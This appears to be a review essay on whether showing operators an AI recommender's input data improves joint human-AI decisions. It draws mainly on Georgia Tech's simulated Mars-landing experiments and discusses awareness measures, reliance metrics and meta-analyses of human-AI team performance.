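# Shared situation awareness in human-AI teams: does giving people the AI's task context improve joint decisions?

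## Situation awareness and the question of shared context

A person has situation awareness when they perceive what matters around them, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Team members need to have part of this awareness in common, and researchers call that part shared situation awareness. Both ideas grew out of the study of pilots and military crews. Researchers now apply them to teams in which an AI recommender proposes or evaluates a course of action and a person makes the final decision. These recommenders assess loan applications, suggest diagnoses and plan flights. Much of the research on them concerns how to explain the AI. A simpler question is whether the team decides better when the person sees the same data about the situation that the AI used.

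Suppose an operator has to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. An AI system uses the weather near the landing site, the positions of the navigation satellites and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere to compute a trajectory and return a "go". The operator sees the "go" and charts of the trajectory but no weather, so if the system has misjudged a dust storm, nothing on the screen will show the storm. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022), in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, used a simulated version of this task in the first of a series of experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Their control group saw roughly what this operator sees.

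### Three levels of awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave situation awareness its standard definition in 1988 and divided it into three levels. Level one is perception of the relevant elements, here a moving dust storm west of the landing site. Level two is comprehension of what those elements mean for the task, here that a storm of this size makes a landing risky. Level three is projection into the near future, here that the storm will reach the site before the probe does. An operator without the weather map fails at level one and so has little basis for comprehension or projection. The trajectory charts help somewhat because they show the expected heating and acceleration, but they reflect the weather only after the AI has processed it.

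The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written largely with military operations in mind, cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics object that the analysis included only significant correlations in the expected direction, so its conclusion was nearly guaranteed. They also say the concept invites circular reasoning, as when someone blames a pilot's error on lost awareness and then cites the error as evidence of the loss.

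### From one person's awareness to a team's

A team can collectively have every fact it needs and still fail because the member who needs those facts does not have them. The National Academies committee therefore defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. In the landing case, the AI receives the weather data, but the member who makes the decision does not.

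Shared situation awareness is narrower because it covers only the requirements that team members have in common, so nobody has to know everything. For example, the operator and the AI both need to know about the storm, but only the operator may need to know that there is no second probe. Having the same picture is also different from having the correct one. The operator and the AI can both be right about the storm, one of them can be wrong, or both can be wrong in the same way. To the team, the last case looks the same as success because nobody disagrees.

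A shared mental model differs from shared situation awareness, although authors often conflate them. A mental model is lasting knowledge of how a thing works, and a shared one covers the task and the teammates' roles, abilities and limits. An operator who knows that a storm is over the site now has situation awareness. Knowing that this particular AI tends to misjudge storms is part of a mental model of the AI, which the operator would need some experience with the system to build. An operator who vetoes a bad "go" with good reason may draw on both. The committee describes awareness as updating continually against a background of more static mental models. It adds that researchers have well-developed objective measures of awareness, but that shared mental models remain hard to measure. The Georgia Tech group treats shared awareness as one part of the shared mental model. Srivastava, Lilly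 and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, concede that their experiments cannot separate the effect of shared awareness from that of the person's mental model.

### What a recommender takes from the person

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision making as a loop of four steps. A person observes by collecting data, orients by analysing the data and forming a picture of the situation, decides on a course of action, and acts. Air Force pilots came to equate situation awareness with the first two steps.

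A recommender takes over some of the person's steps. The AI observes by collecting the weather and satellite data, orients by turning the data into a candidate trajectory, and does part of the deciding by suggesting "go" or "abort". The person keeps the final decision and the action, a role Srivastava and colleagues (2023) call a "safety checkpoint". The person therefore approves or vetoes the suggestion without having done the observing and orienting, the steps in which awareness forms.

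Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, point out that people use recommenders mainly for speed, which typically comes from reducing or removing the need for a human to take in information and judge it. They link the missing judgment to overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong recommendations, and cite Wagner and colleagues' observation that people may assume automation has knowledge they lack. In the landing case that assumption is true, because the AI has the weather data and the operator does not, so deferring to the AI is hard to fault on any single occasion. I would not expect a warning to "stay critical" to change much if the operator has nothing to check the recommendation against.

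The Georgia Tech proposal is to return the observing to the operator, who looks at the weather first and forms a view, while the AI keeps all of its own steps. Because both then do the same observing, some of the time that the recommender saved is lost. The argument for accepting this loss draws on naturalistic decision making, the study of how people decide in demanding real settings. In the slides for their conference talk, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) take from that field the claim that a decision is often trivial once people have put enough time and energy into orientation. That may well be true, but the three works that the 2023 paper cites for a milder version of the claim come from hospitality management, the modelling of consumer choice and the study of beach handball. The claim still needs to be tested for AI-advised decisions.

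### Four things an interface can show

An interface can restore the operator's awareness of the decision in several ways. It can show the AI's inputs, such as the storm map and the satellite positions, or its reasoning, such as a sentence saying that the heating looks risky. It can also show the AI's confidence, say 70%, or its track record, say six correct calls in the last ten landings. The National Academies committee lists all four among the things operators may need, along with the system's goals, plans and current mode.

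An AI's track record helps the operator decide how much to rely on it in general, but not whether it is right about today's storm. Its confidence figure applies to today's storm, though the system may be highly confident and still wrong. Its reasoning links the data to its conclusion, and the operator who reads it has to work backwards from a conclusion already on the screen. The inputs are facts about the weather, not about how the AI works, so the operator can judge them without understanding the system.

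Inputs, statements of uncertainty and explanations overlap somewhat. A wind reading that comes with its age and sensor quality is both an input and a statement of uncertainty. SHAP, a common tool for explaining models, estimates how much each input variable influenced an output, but Srivastava and Feigh object that it does not explain what the variables are or what they mean in the world.

There is some evidence that transparency helps in general. The National Academies committee describes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding an automated agent's reasoning to a basic display raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty information raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by 14%. Those figures concern reasoning and confidence, however, and the committee found that such studies vary so widely in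 the information they show that nobody yet knew which kinds were most valuable in real time.

The question of shared context concerns only the AI's inputs. Task context is information about the state of the task environment, such as the weather or a patient's history, not about how the AI works. Shared context is the part of the task context that the AI used as input and the person also sees.

### The hypothesis and the doubt

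The core of the hypothesis, as Srivastava and Feigh put it, is that if the user and the AI have a joint understanding of the decision environment, a well-functioning AI's recommendation should make sense to the user. In the landing task, the operator studies the storm map, judges the conditions and leans towards "go" or "abort" before the AI's verdict appears. Ideally, the operator then accepts every correct verdict because it fits what they saw on the map, and vetoes every wrong one because it doesn't.

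Sharing the AI's task context is appealing partly for practical reasons. The data already exist because the AI needed them, and the same display works with any algorithm. A company can keep its model confidential, and nobody has to generate an explanation of a deep neural network.

In the 2022 talk, Srivastava and Feigh predicted that awareness of the inputs would make people more robust against overreliance, improve team performance, improve trust, and not add too much workload. Their first experiment used an AI that was always right, so more trust was better, but people should trust an AI less if it makes mistakes. By 2023 they instead predicted that trust would be calibrated, meaning that it would match the AI's reliability. The 2024 journal version, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, reports that the main predictions held, with better awareness and performance,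 calibrated trust, less overreliance, and participants who could identify the situations in which the AI's advice was unsafe to follow.

The first reason to doubt that sharing the AI's context helps is that the benefit depends on the operator's own judgment. A storm map ensures, at most, that the operator perceives the storms. An operator who cannot tell a dangerous storm from a harmless one will probably follow the AI as before. An expert who can already identify the problem from the trajectory charts may not benefit either.

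More data can also leave people less aware. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a study for the US Air Force, noted that the command centre in the 1991 Gulf War had equipment to handle over 700,000 phone calls and 152,000 messages a day. They thought the military already had more data than people could sort through. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams and concluded that teams work best with transparency cues that calibrate reliance "without adding burden". That is a reasonable goal for designers, but the review did not formally appraise the quality of the studies, and a screen full of weather data might add that burden.

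Shared data can also be wrong. If the storm map is six hours old and shows clear sky, the operator and the AI both rely on it and agree. The National Academies committee warns that attacks on the integrity of information can affect the awareness of both humans and AI, and a stale sensor reading can do the same without an attack. The operator might have hesitated without the map, but now the AI's "go" feels like a second opinion even though both opinions rest on the same source. An operator with a fresh wind report that the AI lacked would be a better check on the AI.

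In 2022 the committee listed how much shared awareness a human-AI team needs as an open research question. There may be no single answer, because seeing the AI's inputs could help people notice when it misreads good data but might not help when it correctly interprets bad data.

### In what sense an AI can share awareness

In its account of shared situation awareness, the National Academies committee expects an AI teammate to maintain up-to-date models of the task environment, its human teammates and itself. It notes that "self-awareness" here means only that the system tracks its own performance and capabilities, and does not imply consciousness. On this reading, a system has situation awareness if it holds current information about what matters, relates it to the task and projects how the situation will develop. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) takes a similarly functional approach when it applies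 Endsley's levels to humanoid robots. For these robots, comprehension includes working out what is safe and what is risky, and projection includes anticipating human actions and emerging hazards.

Definitions also differ in what people are meant to be aware of. In *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) define shared awareness as people's awareness of the AI agents and the agents' awareness of the people, though they treat the agents as designed systems and not as people's cultural peers. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* separates awareness of the taskwork, of the agent and of the teamwork. Knowing about a dust storm is awareness of the taskwork, while knowing how reliable the AI is counts as awareness of the agent. Shared context provides awareness of the taskwork directly, but it can improve awareness of the agent only if the operator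 infers the AI's reliability by comparing its verdicts with the weather.

A statistical recommender that maps weather readings to "go" or "abort" has awareness only in a limited, functional sense. It takes in the readings and may predict an outcome, but it can do this without representing them as a storm. The National Academies committee expects people and AI systems to interpret information through quite different mental models, so giving both the same information does not guarantee that they will understand it the same way.

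There is even less to share with a scripted AI. The Georgia Tech researchers fixed their AI's answers in advance, but in the 2022 paper Srivastava and colleagues still counted a participant as having high shared awareness if the participant agreed with the AI on the state of the world and on the initial decision. This measures whether a person reached the answer that the researchers had assigned to the AI. In 2023 Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged that they could not directly verify that shared awareness had risen. They inferred the rise from better team performance, which is close to the circular reasoning that critics of the concept object to. Scripting is less of a problem for the narrower question of shared context, because an experimenter can still show the storm map to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions.

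## How the studies are designed and what they measure

Most experiments on AI advice follow a similar sequence, but they differ in how the AI errs, who takes part and what counts as a good result. Any of these choices can make context look more or less useful than it is.

### One decision, step by step

At the start of each trial, operators in the context group see the storm map and the satellite positions, but the control group does not. Both groups then see the trajectory charts and record an initial judgment of "go" or "abort". Next, they see the AI's recommendation and make a final decision, which may differ from the initial one. The experimenter knows the correct answer and scores both responses.

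Asking the operator to respond both before and after seeing the recommendation lets the experimenter separate two effects of the map. The map may improve the operator's own judgment, which would help even without an AI, and it may change how the operator responds when the AI disagrees. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, there is only one response, and the experimenter can't tell whether an operator who chose "go" followed the AI or would have chosen "go" anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how appropriately people relied on AI advice. Twenty asked for an initial judgment first and four showed the recommendation from the start, so at least two did both.

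Asking for an initial judgment makes people think about the case before they see the advice, whereas many operators outside the laboratory would read the recommendation first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the independent judgment as a precondition for studying reliance, since a person with no view of their own has nothing to weigh against the AI's. That is reasonable for measurement, but a benefit of context found this way may shrink in a workplace where people don't have to commit to a judgment first and must open another tab to see the map.

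### Choices that shape the result

In a between-subjects design, each person works in only one condition, so researchers need enough people for chance differences between the groups to even out. A within-subjects design has everyone work both with and without the map. This takes fewer people because each person's results are compared with their own, but what people learn in one condition can carry over to the next. An operator who learns from the map that the AI fails in storms still knows this when the map is removed, so the control condition looks better than it should. Varying the order of the conditions spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it. Since context is partly meant to help people learn about the AI, a between-subjects design seems safer here.

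With a scripted AI, researchers can set the reliability at exactly, say, 60% and choose where the errors occur, but they can include only errors they have thought of. A real model makes errors that nobody planned, though perhaps too few to study. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) took a middle course. They measured people's accuracy on the tasks, then selected items on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used a real AI and 7 a simulated one.

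Where the AI's errors fall matters as much as how many there are. If they fall at random, the map can still help the operator work out the right answer, but the operator has no error boundary to discover. If the AI fails whenever dust lies over the landing site, an operator with the map can notice this and start rejecting its answers on dusty days. Srivastava and colleagues defend patterned errors by arguing that real algorithms do well on familiar inputs and fail on noisy, degraded or unfamiliar ones. I think that is fair, but when the pattern depends on something that only the context group can see, the experiment tests context under conditions that favour it.

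Outcome feedback tells the operator after each decision whether it was correct. Without it, the operator's main evidence about the AI is how often the two agree, which is poor evidence if the operator is not good at the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies collected for the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Only 10 of the studies gave outcome feedback in any condition. Studies typically had one session with no practice, and the median number of trials was 30, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI fails.

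Relative to the stronger partner working alone, teams did somewhat better in studies with feedback than in studies without it. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations (95% interval -0.01 to 0.69). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may explain the difference. Feedback could matter a good deal when operators are shown the AI's task context, because an operator who sees both the conditions, such as the weather, and the outcome can connect the AI's failures to the conditions in which they occur.

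Twenty of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices as participants, and the other two used people with experience of the domain or of AI. Novices are easy to recruit, but nearly everything they know about dust storms comes from the training video, so how well they can use the map depends on what the experimenter chose to teach them. Experts bring their own knowledge and may also have habits that make them ignore a new display, so results from one group are weak evidence about the other.

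### The comparisons that isolate context

Suppose operators who have the AI and the map choose correctly more often than operators who have only the AI. The map may have helped them catch the AI's errors, or it may have made them better at judging landings themselves. To find out which, researchers need to test people with and without the AI, in each case with and without the map, and also test the AI by itself. The accuracies below are invented.

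| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Human with AI | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Assume the AI alone scores 0.75. Context adds 0.12 for people who have the AI and 0.15 for people who don't. In this example, the map helped people judge a landing, but there is no sign that it helped them use the AI better. Researchers who ran only the two groups with the AI would find the same gain of 0.12 and might credit it to better teamwork. The relevant measure of teamwork is the interaction, which is the gain from context with the AI minus the gain without it, here -0.03. The interaction can still mislead, because people who already score high with the AI's help have less room to improve.

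Without the map, the team scored 0.68, worse than the AI's 0.75 alone, so the operators' vetoes did more harm than good. With the map, the team scored higher than the AI alone. This comparison would help a designer decide whether to pay for the display or the operator.

Initial judgments can stand in for the groups working alone, which saves a lot of money. They are imperfect substitutes because a person who expects advice may try less hard, and one who has seen the AI's answers on earlier trials may have learned from them. Guo and colleagues illustrate another design in their 2024 framework, in which everyone works through all 20 cases unaided and then repeats them with the AI. This measures unaided performance before people see any of the AI's answers, though they may remember the cases the second time.

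An experimenter can also check whether the context has anything to offer. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on an ideal decision-maker who knows how the operator's choices relate to the correct answers. The experimenter calculates the best score this decision-maker could reach from the choices alone, then the best score with the storm map added. The difference is the value of the map beyond what the operator's choices already reflect. If it is near zero, either the map contains little information about the landing or the operators already have the same information from the charts, so a finding that context did not help would be no surprise. Guo, Wu and colleagues also complain that studies often leave unclear how the person and the AI differed in the information they had, which makes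 a poor team result hard to interpret.

### Measuring awareness

These accuracy scores don't measure awareness itself. An operator can correctly choose "abort" out of general caution without knowing about a storm. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 tools for measuring awareness, most with little evidence behind them. They also warn against using performance as a stand-in for awareness, because this assumes a direct causal link between the two and overlooks other influences on performance.

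The tool with the most evidence behind it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. In the landing task, the questions might test perception (where the storm is), comprehension (whether a storm of that size makes a landing risky) and projection (whether the storm will reach the site before the probe does). The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

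One of the reviews that Moens and colleagues cover found that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies. Among the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, the figure was 94%. Researchers had predicted these differences, so the percentages partly reflect how good the predictions were. The reviews differ on whether the freezes disturb the task. One found no harm to performance in any of the 11 studies that tested for it, while another concluded that the technique was intrusive.

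The technique also takes work. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared ways to familiarise people with an AI teammate, and each participant answered 48 questions in 12 surveys. The questions included where the human and the agent were on the map and how much health each had left, which are largely matters of perception. The experiment measured participants' mental models of the agent separately, with a three-question quiz on what it would do in a given scenario, rather than combining both measures in a single score.

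The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible while the operator answers questions one at a time. The experimenter records the speed and accuracy of each answer. An operator who hasn't memorised a storm's position still gets credit for knowing where to find it on the screen, which suits modern work. However, operators can postpone a question until a convenient moment, so their answers tend to come from the calmer parts of the task. SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies in the same review, and 6 of 15 studies found that it worsened performance or workload.

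The simplest method is to ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate ten aspects of the experience after the trial. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the score as U − (D − S), where U is the sum of three ratings of the person's understanding of the situation, D the sum of three ratings of the demands on attention, and S the sum of four ratings of the supply of attention. An operator with U = 15, D = 12 and S = 18 would score 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. A person who concentrates hard on an easy task therefore scores well whether or not they have understood it.

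In the sources that Moens and colleagues cite, most of the studies compared showed no significant correlation between SART and the question-based methods. Self-ratings do correlate with confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded may rate their awareness more highly. Self-ratings are especially unreliable for measuring shared context, because an operator who has never seen a storm map may not know that anything is missing and can honestly report a full understanding.

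SAGAT has a different weakness in these experiments. People who saw the map will do better on questions about where the storm was, which shows only that they looked at it. The questions therefore have to test comprehension and projection. A question about dust storms may also hint to the control group that dust storms matter. I would ask the questions in only some sessions, or leave them until the end, and accept the loss of detail.

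### Why agreement is ambiguous

Researchers can measure shared awareness in a human team by asking two people the same questions and comparing their answers. For a person and an AI, they often use a simpler measure, the share of cases in which both independently reach the same answer. Srivastava and colleagues used this measure and called it "a crude measure" of shared situation awareness.

Agreement between the operator and the AI before the operator sees the AI's answer is a crude measure of shared awareness, because it counts a storm that both missed the same as one that both recognised. It also counts lucky guesses, since an operator guessing at random between two options will match the AI half the time on average. Agreement on the final decision is even harder to interpret, because by then the operator has seen the AI's answer and may have adopted it.

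A little algebra shows how much the total conceals. Let r be the AI's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right. Let a_c be the share of those cases in which the person's choice matches the AI's, and a_i the share of matches when the AI is wrong. When there are only two options, a person who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. So:

Agreement = r·a_c + (1 − r)·a_i

Accuracy = r·a_c + (1 − r)·(1 − a_i)

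The formulas hold for initial judgments and for final decisions alike. They differ only in the last term, where agreement counts the cases in which both are wrong and accuracy counts those in which the person correctly dissents. Here are three invented teams, each with an AI that is right 60% of the time:

| Team | a_c | a_i | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
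| B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Team B agrees with the AI less often than team A but is right more often, so using total agreement to measure shared awareness would wrongly rank team A first. Team A agrees with a wrong answer in 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 of all cases, which is nearly a third of the cases in which it agrees with the AI.

A person who agrees 60% of the time with an AI that is right 60% of the time can have any accuracy from 0.20 to 1.00. Accuracy reaches 1.00 only if the person agrees whenever the AI is right and never when it is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues write that people working with such an AI would ideally agree with it 60% of the time. Team C does this but gets barely half its decisions right, because it is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a correct one. Accepting every recommendation would raise its accuracy to 0.60.

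With a perfectly reliable AI the problem disappears, since r = 1 makes both formulas equal to a_c, but the experiment then cannot distinguish good judgment from obedience. When the AI does make errors, studies can avoid the problem by reporting a_c and a_i separately, as Srivastava and colleagues also do for final decisions. Context should raise a_c and lower a_i. The size of the benefit depends on r, because r determines how often the AI is right or wrong.

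### Trust, reliance and calibration

Many studies ask participants how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and Raees and Papangelis stress that neither guarantees the other. An operator without the storm map may distrust the AI but follow it anyway because they have little else to go on. An operator who has the map may trust the AI in general and still overrule it when the map shows dust over the site.

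Trust ratings may still predict reliance on AI if researchers collect them at the right moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies had found no link between a person's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI assistance, so it tested momentary trust. Participants rated their trust after each problem, and the researchers examined whether that rating was related to participants' willingness to accept the AI's answer on the next problem when it differed from their own initial answer.

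*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes behavioural measures of reliance. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their initial answer for the AI's. For numerical judgments, the weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they move towards the AI's answer. If an operator puts the risk of a crash at 20%, hears 40% from the AI and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right, so a high value may reflect either good judgment or overreliance.

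Guo and colleagues (2024) define reliance using only the cases in which the AI's recommendation differs from the person's initial choice. If an operator initially agrees with the AI in 70 of 100 cases and switches to its answer in 20 of the other 30, final agreement is 90% but reliance is only 67%. The 70 initial agreements are not evidence of reliance, because the operator would have made the same choice without the AI.

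Suppose the AI was right in 20 of those 30 disagreements. An operator who follows it 20 times is well calibrated on average. If those are the 20 cases in which the AI was right, all 30 decisions are correct. If the operator picks the 20 at random, only about 17 are correct, fewer than the 20 from following the AI every time. An average therefore cannot show whether an operator is calibrated case by case, which means relying on the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

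Guo and colleagues separate the two failures by asking how well an ideal decision-maker could do if it followed the AI as often as the operator did. Reliance loss is the shortfall from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The best rate of reliance depends on what the operator can see. In this example, an operator who cannot tell the cases apart should follow the AI all 30 times, while one whose storm map identifies every error should follow it 20 times. Adding the map can therefore make a sensible rate of reliance excessive, even though the AI has not changed.

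*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams of people and AIs answering questions together, reports underreliance of 3.9% and overall overreliance of 1.7%, but these rates have different denominators. Underreliance is a share of the opportunities for the AI to help, and overreliance is a share of the occasions when the humans were initially right. Readers cannot compare the number of errors of each kind without knowing how many opportunities and occasions there were. Overreliance also varied, rising above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

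### Complementary performance

A team achieves complementary performance when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and say the evidence that teams achieve it is mixed and depends on the setting. A weaker standard is that the team does better than the human alone. This standard may be the relevant one when regulations require a person to approve a landing, because the AI could not act alone.

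Teams often meet one standard but not the other. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which AI explanations had improved people's accuracy, and found that in nearly all of them the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one, people predicted income categories with 65% accuracy alone and 73% with the AI, which scored 75% by itself. In their own work, they matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which leaves more room for each to correct the other and makes complementary performance easier to find than with a much stronger AI.

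Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Teams beat humans alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the human or AI alone, whichever scored better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Choosing the better partner by its measured score biases the comparison slightly against the team, because a score can be high partly by luck. I doubt this accounts for the whole shortfall.

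The average combines gains and losses. Teams exceeded both the human alone and the AI alone by 0.46 where the human was the better of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, context should help most when it helps people judge the case, and an extra display that they cannot interpret will help little.

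Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, a difference that the 2024 analysis had not found. The newer analysis leaves out scripted AIs and simple predictive models, which excludes experiments like the Mars landing task.

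Neither meta-analysis reports shared context as a factor, so their averages cannot show whether it helps. They do include evidence that it may not be enough. When people classify birds or judge hotel reviews with an AI's help, they see the same photograph or text as the AI, yet on the hotel reviews the team still did worse than the AI alone.

### How many people, how many scenarios

A claim that context helps operators covers people and situations beyond those in the experiment, so it needs a sample of both. Researchers usually plan the sample of people carefully. As a rough guide, if people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an experiment needs about 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% threshold. Detecting a 10-point interaction, which distinguishes better use of the AI from better judgment, takes about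 twice as many people per group, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes close to 300 per group.

Studies tend to use far fewer scenarios than participants. In an experiment with ten landings and an AI that is right 60% of the time, as in one version of the Mars task, researchers can measure overreliance only on the four landings where the AI is wrong. Suppose the map's effect on accepting wrong advice varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four scenarios, this variation alone gives a standard error of 10 points, however many people take part. With 40 such scenarios, it falls to about 3. An analysis that treats the scenarios as fixed leaves out this uncertainty, so its conclusions apply only to those four landings.

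The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used between 15 and 500 distinct items. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their method weights results by the variation between participants and does not account for the number of items. A study with many people and 15 items can therefore look more precise than it is.

The choice of scenarios also affects what a study can show. If the AI is wrong in every dust storm and right in all clear weather, an operator can score perfectly by ignoring the AI whenever there is dust, without understanding how dust affects a landing. Adding storms that the AI handles correctly and clear days on which it fails would show whether operators understand the case or have only learned to react to dust. Experimenters also make the AI fail often so that they have enough errors to analyse, but an operator whose AI fails once in several hundred landings may well have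 stopped looking at the storm map by the time it fails.

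## The Mars landing experiments with a perfect and an imperfect AI

The Georgia Tech group ran the Mars landing task with two versions of the AI. The AI's recommendation was right on every landing in phase 1 and on six out of ten in phase 2. In phase 1, people who saw the AI's inputs made better initial judgments than the control group, but their final decisions were no better. In phase 2, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations than the control group did.

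The two phases appear in several publications, so it is easy to count them more than once. Srivastava and colleagues reported phase 1 in a 2022 conference paper, then reported it again in the 2023 preprint, along with phase 2. The journal *Cognition, Technology & Work* published the two-phase study in July 2024 as *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*. The conference paper and the preprint give identical test statistics for phase 1 because they describe the same 90 people, so the preprint is not a replication of phase 1. Srivastava and Feigh also used the data as the baseline for their 2024 comparison of context with explanations.

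### One landing, screen by screen

The participant plays the commander of a craft in orbit around Mars. The mission fails unless the crew lands a probe, so aborting has a downside. An "AI Mission Computer" proposes a trajectory, and the participant has unlimited time to decide whether to use it.

In the context groups, each trial opens with three screens about conditions. One shows the navigation satellites. The conference slides by Srivastava and colleagues include examples in which two satellites count as bad coverage, three as okay and five as great. Another screen shows the dust storms near the landing site, with four levels from no risk to high risk. The last shows the angle at which the craft will enter the atmosphere. The participant judges whether conditions are risky or safe enough to land, and then sees the AI's own judgment. The researchers made this judgment correct in every trial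 of both phases, even when the AI's later recommendation was wrong.

The participant next sees six charts of the proposed trajectory. Five plot velocity against altitude, heating rate over time, heat load over time, acceleration over time, and latitude against longitude. The sixth shows landing confidence. Shading marks the safe, risky and dangerous ranges. The participant uses the charts to make an initial judgment, "execute" or "abort", then sees the AI's verdict on the trajectory and makes a final decision.

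Control participants start at the charts, so they neither judge the conditions nor find out how the AI judged them.

The researchers generated the landings with a physics-based simulation, selected those with the mix of characteristics they wanted, and scripted the AI's answers.

### Six versions of the task

Each phase had a 3×2 design. The first factor, context, had three levels. Some participants saw no conditions, some saw the three screens, and some saw the screens and also answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as "Which satellite is closest to Mars?" The questions were meant to make people process the information at least minimally.

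The second factor was whether participants marked the charts. Half marked each of the six charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe", and the other half only looked at them. Marking the charts takes effort but adds no information about conditions, so comparing the two groups is a rough check on whether effort alone improves decisions.

Each phase had 90 participants, with 15 in each of the six combinations. This put 30 people at each level of context, so each phase had only 30 controls. The researchers recruited adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to the combinations. Participants did not need to know anything about spaceflight. The phase 1 sample had 70 women and 20 men.

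Participants watched training videos made for their version of the task and then completed six practice landings, with feedback on whether each decision was correct. Those who met a performance standard went on to ten landings without feedback. The order of the landings was balanced across participants.

The group has described the performance standard in two ways. According to the slides for phase 1, participants had to correctly answer five of six questions about conditions in the last three practice rounds and make correct decisions on two of those three landings. Srivastava and Feigh say participants had to make five correct decisions in six practice landings. The difference could matter because the control group saw no conditions and could not have answered questions about them. Under the rule on the slides, the context groups would have faced an extra test that removed some of their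 less attentive members. The preprint doesn't report how many people failed the practice rounds, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

In phase 2, the researchers made the AI fail in particular weather, and participants had to work out this pattern for themselves. The researchers chose 60% accuracy so that it would be below 70%. Citing earlier research on imperfect automation, they describe 70% as the level at which poor automation begins to affect people.

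### The tests in one place

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether each measure differed between the three levels of context. The F statistic compares the variation between the levels with the variation between people at the same level. If context makes no difference, F averages about 1, and in these experiments it has to exceed about 3.1 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The last column of the table is the share of the variation between people that context accounts for once the other factors are set aside. It equals 2F / (2F + 82), where 82 is the number of participants minus the eight terms in the statistical model.

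| Measure | No context | Context | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, initial agreement | 60–85% | 80–95% | 10.43 | 0.0001 | 20% |
| Phase 1, disagreements resolved in the AI's favour | higher | lower | 18.95 | <0.0001 | 32% |
| Phase 1, final agreement | about 90% | about 90% | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| Phase 2, initial agreement | 60–75% | 55–70% | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
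| Phase 2, final agreement, all landings | closer to the AI | closer to 60% | 2.60 | 0.08 | 6% |
| Phase 2, final agreement when the AI was wrong | higher | towards 40% | 8.12 | 0.0006 | 17% |

These tests show that the three levels are not all the same, but not which ones differ. The preprint does not test pairs of levels against each other, so it does not show whether answering questions about the storm map is better than just looking at it.

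### Phase 1: an AI that is always right

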